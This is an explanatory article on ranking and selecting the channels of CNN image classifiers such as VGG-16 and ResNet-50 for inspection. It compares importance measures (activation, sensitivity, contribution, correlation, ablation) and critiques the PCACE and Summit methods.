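# Choosing which channels of an image classifier to inspect: class-specific importance rankings

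## What is a channel, and why can a person not look at all of them?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each of a fixed list of categories, or classes. For most of the 2010s, the standard design was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer transforms the output of the one before it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, on a large set of labelled photographs, usually ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

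VGG-16 is a convenient example because its layout is regular. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it, with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The network takes a colour image 224 pixels square and outputs 1,000 numbers, one per class.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. In VGG-16 each filter is a small block of weights covering a 3×3 patch of whatever comes into the layer. The filter slides across the input one position at a time. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The grid of results is the filter's activation map. For filter $k$, with weights $W_k$ and constant $b_k$, the value at position $(u,v)$ is

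$$A_k(u,v)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}W_k(i,j,c)\,A'_c(u+i,\,v+j)\Big)$$

where $A'_c$ is the $c$-th grid coming in from the layer below. In the first layer there are three such grids: the red, green and blue values of the photograph.

A channel is the output of one filter in a layer, and it gives one activation map per image. Since the filter applies the same weights at every position, one that responds to a diagonal edge will respond to it anywhere in the photograph. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 channels, so each filter in the second layer reads 64 maps and has 3×3×64 = 576 weights. Simonyan and Zisserman double the number of channels after each shrinking step until it reaches 512, while the maps shrink from 224×224 values in the first layer to 14×14 in the last convolutional layer. Papers often use "unit", "filter", "neuron" and "feature map" for the same thing.

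The fully connected layers turn the last maps into a class score $s_c$ for each class, also called a logit. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The difference between a class's score and its probability matters when crediting a channel with a result. Take a toy classifier with three classes and scores of 5 for Egyptian cat, 3 for tabby and 1 for fox. The softmax gives Egyptian cat a probability of 0.87. If the tabby score drops to 0, that probability rises to 0.98, even though the Egyptian cat score is still 5. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesised pictures of whole classes in *Feature Visualization* (2017), they found that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the rival classes unlikely, and they got better pictures by raising the class's score instead.

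### Two ways to picture a channel

An activation map can be viewed as a picture, but it shows a channel's response to only one photograph. VGG-16 produces 4,224 maps per image, or about 211 million for the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Maps from the deeper layers are also too coarse to show much. Researchers therefore prefer pictures that summarise a channel across images, and there are two common kinds.

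Top-activating images are the simpler kind. The researcher runs a dataset through the network, records how strongly the channel responds to each photograph (for example, the mean or maximum of its activation map), and keeps the few photographs with the highest values. If the top nine all show striped fabric, a reasonable first guess is that the channel detects stripes.

Feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, makes a new image instead. Write $a_k(x)$ for the channel's activation on image $x$, for instance the average over its map. The aim is the image

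$$x^*=\arg\max_x\, a_k(x)$$

and the method for finding it is gradient ascent. The procedure starts from random noise and computes, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise the activation and by how much. It then moves all the pixels a small step in that direction, and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x+\gamma\,\frac{\partial a_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

with $\gamma$ the step size. This is the machinery of training turned around. In training the image stays put and the weights move; here the weights stay put and the pixels move.

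Left to itself, the procedure fails. Olah and colleagues report that it yields noise and fine-grained nonsense patterns to which the network nonetheless responds strongly, and tuning the step size does not cure it. They do not fully understand why, though they put part of the blame on layers that skip positions or shrink the maps, since these leave a checkerboard in the gradient. The remedy is regularisation, meaning some extra pressure towards images that resemble real ones. In its simplest form it is a penalty $R(x)$ on unnatural images:

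$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\big[a_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

with $\lambda$ setting how much the penalty counts. One family of remedies penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step, which suppresses noise but also suppresses genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive such handling can grow. The most forceful remedy brings in a second model that has learned what photographs look like. Its pictures are the most lifelike, and for that reason the hardest to interpret, because a viewer cannot tell what came from the classifier and what from the helper.

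A photograph that excites a channel contains much else besides what excited it, and if two things always occur together in the dataset, the photographs can't show which one the channel responds to. Synthesising an image by optimisation can separate them, at least in principle, but it tends to give one extreme example and miss the rest of the range of things that excite the channel. Olah and colleagues show a channel whose synthesised image looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they made the optimiser produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The top-activating photographs were consistent with this, and included a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture.

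So one picture per channel is the minimum, and a careful reader wants both a real photograph and a synthesised image. If only one is available, the evidence favours photographs. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people reference pictures for a channel and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. Real photographs helped more than synthesised images for every model on which they tested both.

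### Counting the channels

For VGG-16 the count follows from the published layer table. The 13 convolutional layers come in five blocks:

$$2\times64+2\times128+3\times256+3\times512+3\times512=4{,}224$$

ResNet-50 takes more care. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built it from a first layer of 64 channels and four stages of repeated blocks, each block containing three convolutions. The stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks:

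$$64+3(64+64+256)+4(128+128+512)+6(256+256+1024)+3(512+512+2048)=22{,}720$$

The network also has shortcuts, connections that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the block's output. Most shortcuts copy their input unchanged, but the number of channels changes at the start of each stage, so the shortcut there uses a convolution to give the input as many channels as the output. These four convolutions have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, 3,840 in all, which brings the total to 26,560. They are convolutional channels like any other, but one could reasonably leave them out, because the network adds their output directly to another set of maps and many people would look only at the sum.

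Inception-v3, a later Google design with several parallel branches in each block, has 17,216 filters before the layer that computes the class scores, according to *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020). Zimmermann and colleagues count roughly 7,000 units in an earlier version, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

To estimate the total time, suppose a person spends 30 seconds on each channel, looking at one picture and writing down a guess.

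| Network | Convolutional channels | Hours at 30 seconds each | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4,224 | 35 | 4.4 |
| GoogLeNet | about 7,000 | 58 | 7.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 17,216 | 143 | 18 |
| ResNet-50, shortcuts left out | 22,720 | 189 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, shortcuts included | 26,560 | 221 | 28 |

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that offers a rough check on the assumption. For each feature, paid participants saw a synthesised image, nine top-activating photographs and nine heatmaps. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in a few words. The features came from vision transformers, a newer kind of network, rather than from convolutional channels, but the display is much the same. The 377 people who passed the quality checks gave about 13,400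 responses, or about 36 each, in sessions of 10 to 13 minutes. Counting the time spent on practice trials, each response took 17 to 22 seconds. At that pace, inspecting every channel in VGG-16 would still take 20 to 26 hours, without allowing for fatigue, second looks or comparisons between channels.

### Rendering is cheap, reading is not

The computation needed to make pictures of the channels and the time a person needs to look at them both grow with the number of channels. A computer can handle the first. Olah and colleagues published a picture of every channel in GoogLeNet in 2017, using 2,560 optimisation steps per image. The same setting applied to all of VGG-16 would take about 10.8 million steps, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

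For comparison, Simonyan and Zisserman trained their networks for 370,000 rounds of 256 images, or about 95 million such passes, and each network took two to three weeks on four graphics cards. Rendering every channel would therefore take about a ninth of the work of training, or around two days on their 2014 machine. Finding top-activating images takes even less computation, because the program can run one forward pass over the dataset and keep a running list of the few photographs that activate each channel most.

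The other limit is human attention, which faster hardware does not increase. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their test on every unit in GoogLeNet, a network then nine years old, with about 30 people judging each unit, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around 25,000 US dollars. They called a full evaluation infeasible. A lone researcher does not need 30 opinions on each channel and could get through VGG-16 in a working week. But they would have to repeat the work for the next network, or after retraining the old one, and their judgement would probably be worse on the four-thousandth picture than on the fortieth.

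Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) make a related complaint in *SUMMIT*, which describes an interactive tool for exploring GoogLeNet. They write that inspecting explanations one photograph at a time "quickly becomes tiresome" beyond a handful of images, and that the user still has to compare the explanations by hand to find out what a class has in common.

### How researchers chose their examples

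Nobody can read pictures of every channel, so researchers have to choose which ones to inspect, and for years they had little method for choosing. *PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021), which ranks channels by how closely their activations track the class score, notes that showing every channel of VGG-16 would have required 4,224 images, and that previous authors "needed to make an arbitrary choice" of what to illustrate. Ghorbani and Zou, who rank channels by the effect of switching them off, made much the same point a year earlier. They write that people often visualise randomly selected neurons from different layers, that the analysis is "often ad-hoc", and that it is typically unclear which channels deserve investigation.

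Both papers were offering a method, so some exaggeration would be natural. "Random" is not quite the right word for the article by Olah and colleagues, which Ghorbani and Zou cite in support. The channels in it look chosen to make a point. One responds to many kinds of ball, and another to cats, foxes and car bodies. One set of pictures, showing random combinations of channels, is captioned as "hand-picked for interpretability". Choosing channels that make good illustrations is sensible in an article explaining a technique, and the full set of channel pictures was available to anyone who wanted to check, but the chosen ones are a poor guide to what a typical channel looks like.

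Truly random sampling is the right way to estimate an average across a model's units. Zimmermann and colleagues used it to estimate each model's average interpretability, drawing 84 units per model. For each draw, they picked a random layer and then a random unit within it, because drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, which have more units.

Random sampling is a poor way to find out how a network recognises zebras. Suppose 40 of the 4,224 channels in VGG-16 account for most of its ability to recognise them. A random sample of 40 channels will contain 0.4 of these on average, and about two times in three it will contain none, so the researcher may look at 40 pictures and learn nothing about zebras.

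In their conclusion, Olah and colleagues list "finding which units are most meaningful for understanding neural net activations" among the issues that stand out for future work. Casacuberta and colleagues cite this passage as the problem they set out to solve. Their reading is fair but a little narrow. Earlier in the article, Olah and colleagues doubt whether single neurons are the right things to study and consider combinations of them as an alternative, so "which units" may well cover the choice between channels and combinations as well as the choice among channels.

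Even someone who studied all 4,224 pictures would still need to find out which channels matter for a particular class. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that a channel's picture does not depend on any class. The image that most excites channel 200 is the same whether the person is interested in zebras or church towers. After seeing pictures of fur, wheels and diagonal stripes, they could guess that the stripes matter for zebras, but they could not learn from the pictures alone whether the network uses that channel to compute its zebra score.

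## What can "important for a class" mean?

To rank channels for zebras, a researcher has to bring zebras into the calculation, and most methods do this with the same recipe. Take a set of zebra photographs, give each channel a number on each photograph, average over the photographs and sort. If $X$ is the set of images of the class and $m_k(x)$ is the number for channel $k$ on image $x$, the importance of the channel is

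$$I_k=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} m_k(x)$$

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) applied this recipe to GoogLeNet. They took groups of five ImageNet classes, such as five kinds of dog or five kinds of boat, and scored every channel on 30 images per class. They then combined the scores class by class and kept the few channels with the highest values. They did this with four versions of $m_k$, and some versions gave much more useful channels than others. When researchers choose $m_k$, they are deciding what "important" means, sometimes without saying so.

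### Five things to measure

The simplest measure of importance is firing strength, the channel's activation $a_k(x)$. It depends on the class only through the choice of photographs and doesn't use the class score.

Sensitivity is how fast the class score $s$ changes as the channel's activation $a_k$ rises, $\partial s/\partial a_k$. Contribution is the part of the score that comes from the channel. When the score is a weighted sum of activations, the contribution is the weight times the activation. For channels deeper in the network, there are several competing formulas.

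Sensitivity and contribution are easy to confuse. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) distinguish them in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with an example of two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that grow in ten years to a capital of $1.05x_1+10x_2$. The final capital is more sensitive to the second investment, so an extra dollar should go there, where it returns about ten times as much. But if the investor started with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, the first contributes more to the final capital, \$105,000 compared with \$10,000.

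*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the units also differ, with sensitivity measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output. This difference matters when a channel is rescaled. If we multiply a channel's activations by ten and divide the weights applied to them by ten, the network's output doesn't change. The channel's firing strength rises tenfold and its sensitivity falls tenfold, but its contribution stays the same.

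The fourth candidate is correlation, meaning how closely the channel's activation rises and falls with the class score across images. A single image has no correlation, so the researcher computes it once over the whole set instead of averaging per-image values. Casacuberta and colleagues use a flexible version of correlation. The fifth candidate is the loss of class accuracy, meaning how many fewer images of the class the network gets right when the researcher switches the channel off (ablation).

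### A three-channel example

As a hypothetical example, a classifier has two classes and three channels in its last layer, and we run it on three images of the class under study. Channel a has an activation of 2 on every image. Channel b has activations of 0, 1 and 2. Channel c always has the same activation as b, but nothing later in the network uses its output. The class score is $3a+b$ and the rival class's score is $3a+0.5$.

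The class score is therefore 6, 7 and 8 on the three images, while the rival scores 6.5 on each. The network classifies the second and third images correctly, so class accuracy, here the share of the three images on which the class outscores its rival, is 2/3.

| Measure | a | b | c | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 2 | 1 | 1 | What does the network detect in images of this class? |
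| Sensitivity of the class score | 3 | 1 | 0 | Which channel would move the score most if it changed a little? |
| Mean contribution to the class score | 6 | 1 | 0 | Where does the score come from? |
| Correlation with the class score | none | 1 | 1 | What varies along with the score within the class? |
| Loss of class accuracy when switched off | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | Which channel can the network not do without? |
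| Mean contribution to the difference between the two scores | 0 | 1 | 0 | Why this class and not its rival? |

Channel a supplies 6 points of an average score of 7, so it ranks first by firing strength, sensitivity and contribution. Its correlation with the score is undefined, because the channel never varies and the formula would divide by its standard deviation of zero. Channel c correlates perfectly with the score but has no effect on it.

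Switching channels off gives yet another answer. Without b, the class score is 6 on every image, below the rival's 6.5, and accuracy falls from 2/3 to 0. Without a, the class scores are 0, 1 and 2 and the rival's is 0.5. The network still gets the same two images right, because both scores fall by 6 and the decision depends only on which is higher. The result also depends on how the researcher switches the channel off. Holding b at its average of 1 instead of at zero gives a class score of 7 on all three images, and accuracy rises to 3/3.

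All of these rankings are valid, but the last two rows of the table are the most relevant to how the network tells zebras from other animals. For this purpose, a large contribution to the class score alone can be misleading.

### Important compared with which class?

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the situation of channel a in general terms. If a channel has the same weight for every class, it has no effect after the softmax, because its term cancels:

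$$p=\frac{e^{3a+b}}{e^{3a+b}+e^{3a+0.5}}=\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+e^{0.5}}$$

To fix this, they subtract a channel's average weight over all classes from each of its weights, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Channel a's weights of 3 and 3 both become 0, and channel b's weights of 1 and 0 become 0.5 and −0.5.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) takes the argument further. Adding the same arbitrary function of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but it can completely change the sensitivity of each score. The paper concludes that individual class scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". That wording is strong, since each score does help to decide the outcome, but the underlying point holds. The loss does not determine the part that all the scores share, so a channel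 can contribute heavily to a class score for reasons unrelated to the class.

One way around this is to measure the effect on the class's probability instead of its score. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which reimplemented a method of this kind, finds that it better explains why the network chose one class over the others. The weakness of using probabilities is that they level off near 1. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, an output squashes the sum of two inputs into the range from 0 to 1. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first gets a credit of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, although the first input hasn't changed. The difference between two classes' scores doesn't level off in this way, and it also removes whatever the two scores share.

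With 1,000 classes, however, we have to choose the rival class. If we add a third class with a constant score of 5 to the example, the network still gets the same two images right. But without channel a, the class scores of 0, 1 and 2 are all below 5, so accuracy drops to 0 and channel a is now as important as b. In a real network, a channel for fur might support Egyptian cat and tabby equally and fire engine not at all. It would then help distinguish either cat from a fire engine, but not the two cats from each other.

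The sensitivity of the probability amounts to a compromise between rivals. Let $s$ and $p$ be the score and probability of the class under study, and let $j$ run over all classes. Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_k}=p\sum_j p_j\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_k}-\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_k}\right)$$

Each rival class counts in proportion to its probability, so the most probable rivals count most. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the corresponding rule for heatmaps.

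### Ranking by firing strength: Summit

Hohman and colleagues built Summit around the first of the five measures, using a procedure they call activation aggregation. For each image and each of nine layers of GoogLeNet, the program records the maximum of every channel's activation map and rescales these maxima to add up to 1. It then selects channels from the largest maximum down until their total reaches 3%. A channel's importance for a class is the number of the class's images for which it was selected. They considered selecting a fixed number of channels per image, but this would work poorly for images where one channel dominates or many have similar maxima.

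The attraction is cost. Activation aggregation needs only a forward pass per image, and Hohman and colleagues could process the whole ImageNet training set.

Their best-known example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. In the early layers, the leading channels for this class respond to fingers, hands and people, because most of the training photographs show someone holding up a catch. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses its people detectors to represent the class. They may well be right, but firing strength can't establish it, because channels for hands would fire on these photographs whether or not the tench score depended on them. Summit also traces which channels drive which others from one layer to the next, but that step doesn't involve the class score either.

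A channel can also fire strongly for reasons unrelated to the class. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that fired strongly whatever the image, including one that responds to the edge of the picture frame. These channels had wrongly appeared important for many classes, so the researchers excluded them and reran the analysis. And because activations in these networks are never negative, you can't tell from firing strength whether a channel raises or lowers the class score.

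Dhamdhere and colleagues measured how much a channel's firing and its influence can differ. For each of 100 images, they took the ten channels that ranked highest on each measure, switched them off one at a time and recorded the fall in the predicted class's score. The correlation between the measure and the fall was 0.07 for activation, which is close to no relationship, 0.79 for conductance (their own measure of contribution) and 0.92 for activation multiplied by sensitivity. They warn that the 0.92 is partly an artefact, because multiplying activation by sensitivity is nearly the same calculation as switching off one channel. Looking only at the top ten probably lowers the correlations, since those channels differ less from one another than channels in general.

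Their experiment with groups of five classes supports the same conclusion. They trained a simple classifier on the selected channels alone and tested it on new images. With five channels, it was right 47% of the time using those chosen by activation and 69% using those chosen by conductance. With 20 channels, it was right 60% and 88% of the time. The test was small, with about 20 images per class, and it shows which channels help predict a class, which is not quite the same as which ones the network uses.

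A ranking by average activation can also miss channels that matter for only some of a class's images. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) found an Inception-v3 channel that fires on only one of two groups of goldfish pictures, one showing single fish and the other shoals. This channel isn't among the most active for goldfish. They add that the channels contributing most to a class can behave almost identically on all its images, as channel a does. This evidence is only suggestive, because their method used channel activations to form the groups.

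Hohman and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to measure a channel's importance, and that other scores could replace activations in their procedure.

### Signs, layers and maps

A ranking still depends on three smaller decisions, and papers often mention them only in passing.

Contributions and correlations can be negative, so the researcher has to decide whether to keep the sign. Suppose the toy network had a fourth channel with a mean contribution of −4. A signed ranking would put it last, after c, which does nothing. A ranking by absolute value would put it second, after a. Signed values are better for finding what counts in favour of a class, and absolute values for finding what affects the score at all. Ancona and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison because it takes absolute values and so hides evidence against a class. Casacuberta and colleagues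 also take absolute values, but this probably made little difference, since they report that very few of their correlations were negative. It also matters whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. A channel that adds 5 to the score on half the images and subtracts 5 on the other half has an average contribution of 0, but an average absolute contribution of 5. Looking at both ends of a signed ranking would find channels with strongly negative averages, but it would still miss this one.

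Another decision is whether to rank channels within each layer or all together. Conductance values in any one layer add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a blank one, so every layer has the same total. If that total is 12.8, the average channel gets 0.2 in a layer with 64 channels and 0.025 in a layer with 512, so a single list would tend to favour layers with fewer channels. Raw activations have a similar problem, since their scale differs from layer to layer, and Summit counts its leading channels separately in each layer. Casacuberta and colleagues note that their values all lie between 0 and 1 and could therefore go into one list, but they too rank layer by layer. Loss of class accuracy is the easiest measure to compare across layers, because the researcher always measures it at the network's output.

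Finally, a channel produces a whole activation map, but most rankings need a single number for each channel. Suppose two channels have 14×14 maps, one with a value of 20 in a single position and 0 everywhere else, and the other with a value of 1 everywhere. The first ranks higher by maximum (20 against 1), while the second ranks higher by mean (1 against about 0.1). Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know how strongly a feature such as a dog's ear was present, and a mean would dilute a small but clear one. Casacuberta and colleagues object that both summaries discard too much information, and use a compressed version of the entire map in their calculation. Contributions can more naturally be summed over all positions, as Dhamdhere and colleagues do. In a network such as ResNet-50, which averages each map from the last convolutional layer before computing the class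 scores, only the mean of each of those maps can affect the result.

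## How does ranking by correlation with the class score work?

A channel is a natural candidate for inspection if its response rises and falls with the class score from one photograph to the next. Casacuberta and colleagues built PCACE on this idea. It combines two statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and Alternating Conditional Expectation (ACE).

An ordinary correlation coefficient would miss two things that are likely in a deep network. First, the layers between a channel and the class score aren't linear, so the score may rise steeply and then level off, or be high when the channel responds either very weakly or very strongly. Second, the score may depend on where in the activation map the channel responds, as well as how strongly. PCACE allows for both, but the flexibility this requires also makes its results harder to trust.

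### From photographs to a matrix

To rank the channels of one layer for Egyptian cats, we run a set of Egyptian cat photographs through the network. For each channel, PCACE flattens each photograph's activation map into a column of a matrix $M$ and puts the photograph's class score into a vector $v$. With 500 images and 26×26 maps, $M$ has 676 rows and 500 columns. Casacuberta and colleagues allow training images, new images or a mixture, but recommend using only one class so that the ranking is specific to it.

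This matrix is often too large to use directly. A map in the first layer of VGG-16 has 224×224 = 50,176 positions, and the running time of ACE grows in proportion to the number of variables. The program also fails if a channel gives the same value on every image at some position, which can happen in a corner that no handwritten digit reaches, because it divides by the standard deviation there, which is zero.

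PCA deals with both problems. It replaces the positions with a smaller number of weighted combinations, called components, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. In photographs of cats, one component might measure whether the left or the right half of the map is more active.

However, PCA doesn't use the class score, so it keeps a component that varies a lot between images even if it is unrelated to the score, and may discard one that varies little but correlates strongly with the score.

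ACE then measures how strongly the remaining components can be made to correlate with the class score. PCACE repeats this procedure for every channel in the layer and ranks the channels by the absolute value of the correlation.

### Alternating Conditional Expectation

Ordinary linear regression predicts a response $Y$, here the class score, from a weighted sum of predictors $X_1,\dots,X_p$, here the components:

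$$Y=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\beta_iX_i+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error. ACE comes from Breiman and Friedman (1982), in *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1985. It replaces the weights with functions of any shape, and applies a function to the response as well:

$$\theta(Y)=\alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i(X_i)+\varepsilon$$

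The functions have an average of zero, so the constant $\alpha$ drops out, and ACE looks for the ones that minimise

$$e^2=\frac{E\big\{\big[\theta(Y)-\sum_i\phi_i(X_i)\big]^2\big\}}{\mathrm{Var}[\theta(Y)]}$$

$e^2$ is the share of the variance of the transformed score that the components do not explain. Breiman and Friedman prove that the minimum of $e^2$ is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the highest correlation between the two sides that any choice of functions can achieve. A minimum unexplained share of 0.36 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. PCACE uses this correlation as the channel's importance.

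ACE finds one function at a time while holding the others fixed, which is easier than finding them all at once. Suppose there is only one component. ACE starts with the class score, rescaled to have a variance of 1. For each value of the component, it averages the scores of the images with about that value, which gives the first version of $\phi$. Then, for each value of the class score, it averages $\phi$ over the images with about that score and rescales the result to get the new $\theta$. Each step lowers the error or leaves it the same, and ACE alternates between the two until the error stops falling. With several components, it updates the $\phi_i$ one after another, fitting each to what the others leave unexplained, before updating $\theta$ again.

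With 300 images, hardly any two have exactly the same class score, so ACE has to average over images with similar scores. The procedure that does this averaging is called a smoother, and it requires a choice of how wide a range of scores to include. Breiman and Friedman used a smoother that adjusts the width to the data.

ACE can find relationships that ordinary correlation misses. In a university lecture, *Correlation analysis 3*, Tibshirani (2013) gives the example of points on a perfect circle, which have an ordinary correlation of 0 and an ACE correlation of 1. Breiman and Friedman also tried ACE on house prices in 506 districts of Boston, where earlier researchers had picked transformations for 13 predictors by hand. ACE reduced the unexplained share of variance from 0.20 to 0.11.

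One problem this flexibility causes for ranking channels is that the correlation doesn't show whether a channel raises or lowers the class score. A channel that lowers the score for Egyptian cat can rank as high as one that raises it. The fit removes this difference even before the final step of taking the absolute value, because reversing the sign of every $\phi_i$ turns a negative correlation into a positive one. In theory, then, negative values shouldn't occur, and the few that Casacuberta and colleagues report probably mean that the fit went wrong.

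The other is that ACE fits a separate $\theta$ for each channel. For one channel, $\theta$ might be close to the class score itself, while for another it might be a U-shaped curve that groups the highest-scoring cats with the lowest-scoring ones and separates both from the middle. PCACE would rank the two correlations in the same list, although they measure association with different transformations of the score. The simplest safeguard would be to plot $\theta$ for the top few channels, or to require it to rise with the score. Breiman and Friedman included that restriction as an option in their program.

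### Digits, cats and polluted streets

Casacuberta and colleagues first tried PCACE on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each digit, they ranked the channels in the first convolutional layer of a small network, using 500 training images of that digit. Each channel's activation map had 676 positions. Many of the top channels responded to the digit's surroundings and details instead of its overall shape. These "reverse channels", as the researchers called them, have filters whose weights are negative on average. They were active on real digits but almost inactive on an image synthesised to maximise the digit's class score.

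For ImageNet, they used 300 random photographs per class and ranked the channels in every convolutional layer of VGG-16 and of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. For Egyptian cat in VGG-16, no channel in the first layer had a correlation above 0.32, while the top value in "Features 28", the last convolutional layer in the usual PyTorch numbering, was above 0.65. The lowest values tended to be lower in the deeper layers than in the early ones. This pattern is plausible because deeper channels are closer to the output and more specialised, so some should track the class score closely and many should have little to do with cats.

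Casacuberta and colleagues used the ranking to produce a single figure showing feature visualisations of the top five channels for Egyptian cat in each of the 13 layers. A person could look at these 65 pictures, instead of 4,224, in about half an hour at 30 seconds each. The pictures become more complex from layer to layer, as one would expect from almost any selection of channels. Casacuberta and colleagues did not compare them with 65 pictures of random channels, so the figure doesn't show whether the ranking led to more informative pictures.

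The last experiment used a network with one output instead of a list of classes. Suel, the second author of the PCACE paper, and other colleagues had earlier adapted ResNet-18 to predict the annual level of nitrogen dioxide from street photographs of London. Casacuberta and colleagues selected 300 photographs from the most polluted tenth of the city, all with true and predicted levels above 84 micrograms per cubic metre, and correlated the channels of the first layer with the prediction. Channel 45 ranked second and responded to trees, even where they filled a very small part of the image, while the two lowest-ranked channels did not respond to trees. A heatmap of the image regions that raised the prediction mostly highlighted the road.

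They conclude that trees are probably among the best predictors of pollution, and treat this as a sign that the ranking works. This reads too much into one example. All 300 photographs come from highly polluted streets, so the ranking can only show what distinguishes the most polluted of these streets from the rest, and trees may not distinguish polluted streets from clean ones. PCACE also doesn't show whether the network predicts more or less pollution when a photograph contains more trees.

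Each filter in the first layer of ResNet-18 covers 7×7 pixels of the photograph, far too small an area to recognise a tree, so "detector" is a loose term for channel 45. The channel must respond to something simpler, such as a colour or a fine texture, that leaves and branches have and London brick mostly lacks. This makes it less surprising that the network has such a channel even though ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include one for trees.

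### Why does the channel that follows the cat rank last?

The ranking for Egyptian cat in the first layer of ResNet-18 surprisingly placed channel 24, which consistently highlighted the cat itself, last of 64. Channel 6, which responded most strongly to whatever was immediately next to the cat, came second. Casacuberta and colleagues found similar channels for German shepherd and church, and again in VGG-16. The top channels tended to respond to other objects or to the edges of shapes, and those that highlighted the main object were "scarce".

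They interpret this to mean that channels encode much more than the object a class is named after, and that gradient-based methods tend to lose this information. They point out that a channel's PCACE value did not correlate with its mean or maximum activation on the synthesised image of the class. An image synthesised to look as much like a cat as possible need not include the sofa. They therefore recommend using both kinds of method together.

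Networks do use context, so they may be right about the sofa. But there are simpler explanations for the ranking.

One is that the channel that follows the cat varies too little to correlate strongly with the cat score. Every photograph in the set contains a cat, and a channel that responds about equally to all of them can't account for the differences between their scores, however much it adds to each. Channel a in the three-channel example above has this problem. Suppose the cat score is $2f+g$. Channel $f$ responds to fur and averages 10 on cats, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Channel $g$ responds to upholstery and has a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently.

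| Images used | Correlation of fur channel with cat score | Correlation of upholstery channel with cat score |
|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Half cats, half images without fur | 0.995 | 0.10 |

In the second row, $f$ averages 0 on the images without fur and everything else stays the same. The order of the channels reverses, even though the network is the same in both rows. With only cat images, the ranking reflects what makes one cat photograph score higher than another. When we add other images, it reflects what makes cats score higher than everything else, which is probably what most people mean when they ask which channels matter for cats.

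Casacuberta and colleagues suggest running PCACE on a mixture of classes, but only to obtain an overall ranking, and with the score of each image's own class as the response. To rank channels for cats, the response has to be the cat score for every image, including the fire engines. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) presents an interactive tool for inspecting channels. By default, the tool orders channels by how far apart their activations are for different classes, summed over all pairs of classes, and it doesn't use the class score. A channel that responds equally to all cats and to nothing else would rank high in this ordering.

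Channel 24 could rank last because it varies too little, but it could also rank last because most of its variation reflects where the cat is. PCACE works with every position in the map, and a channel that follows the cat will vary a good deal at any one position, because the cat is on the left in some photographs and on the right in others. PCA would then keep the components that describe the cat's position, since they vary the most. But a good classifier should give a cat about the same score wherever it is, so ACE would find that these components have little to do with the score.

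The surroundings may also track the score only because they vary with something else, such as how much of the frame the cat fills. A close-up of a cat leaves little room for furniture. If close-ups also get higher scores, a channel that responds to furniture will track the score even if the network doesn't use furniture to compute it. PCACE values have no direction, so they can't show whether more background goes with a higher score or a lower one.

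The distinction between object and surroundings may not mean much for MNIST digits, which are white on black. A channel that is active everywhere except on the digit produces a negative of it with the same outline, so a network that relies on such a channel may still be using only the digit.

The evidence for all of this is a handful of activation maps. Casacuberta and colleagues do not count how many top channels respond to the main object and how many to something else, and they chose different channels for different figures to show a range. For the first layer, the description "responds to the object next to the cat" has the same problem as "detects trees". A 7×7 filter might well respond more strongly to the colour of the carpets and cushions in these photographs, but it can't detect that they are next to a cat.

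### What a flexible fit finds in noise

A more basic question about any PCACE value is whether the correlation exists outside the 300 photographs used to calculate it. ACE searches for the functions that give the highest correlation, and the more freedom it has, the more easily it can fit accidents of the sample. Tibshirani points out that with no restriction on the functions, any sample would have a correlation of 1. If every image has its own activation and its own score, we can choose functions that match them pair by pair. Only the smoother prevents this, so the correlation depends on the smoother. Casacuberta and colleagues prefer ACE to some rival methods because it is "entirely automatic", but the choice of smoother is part of what it automates.

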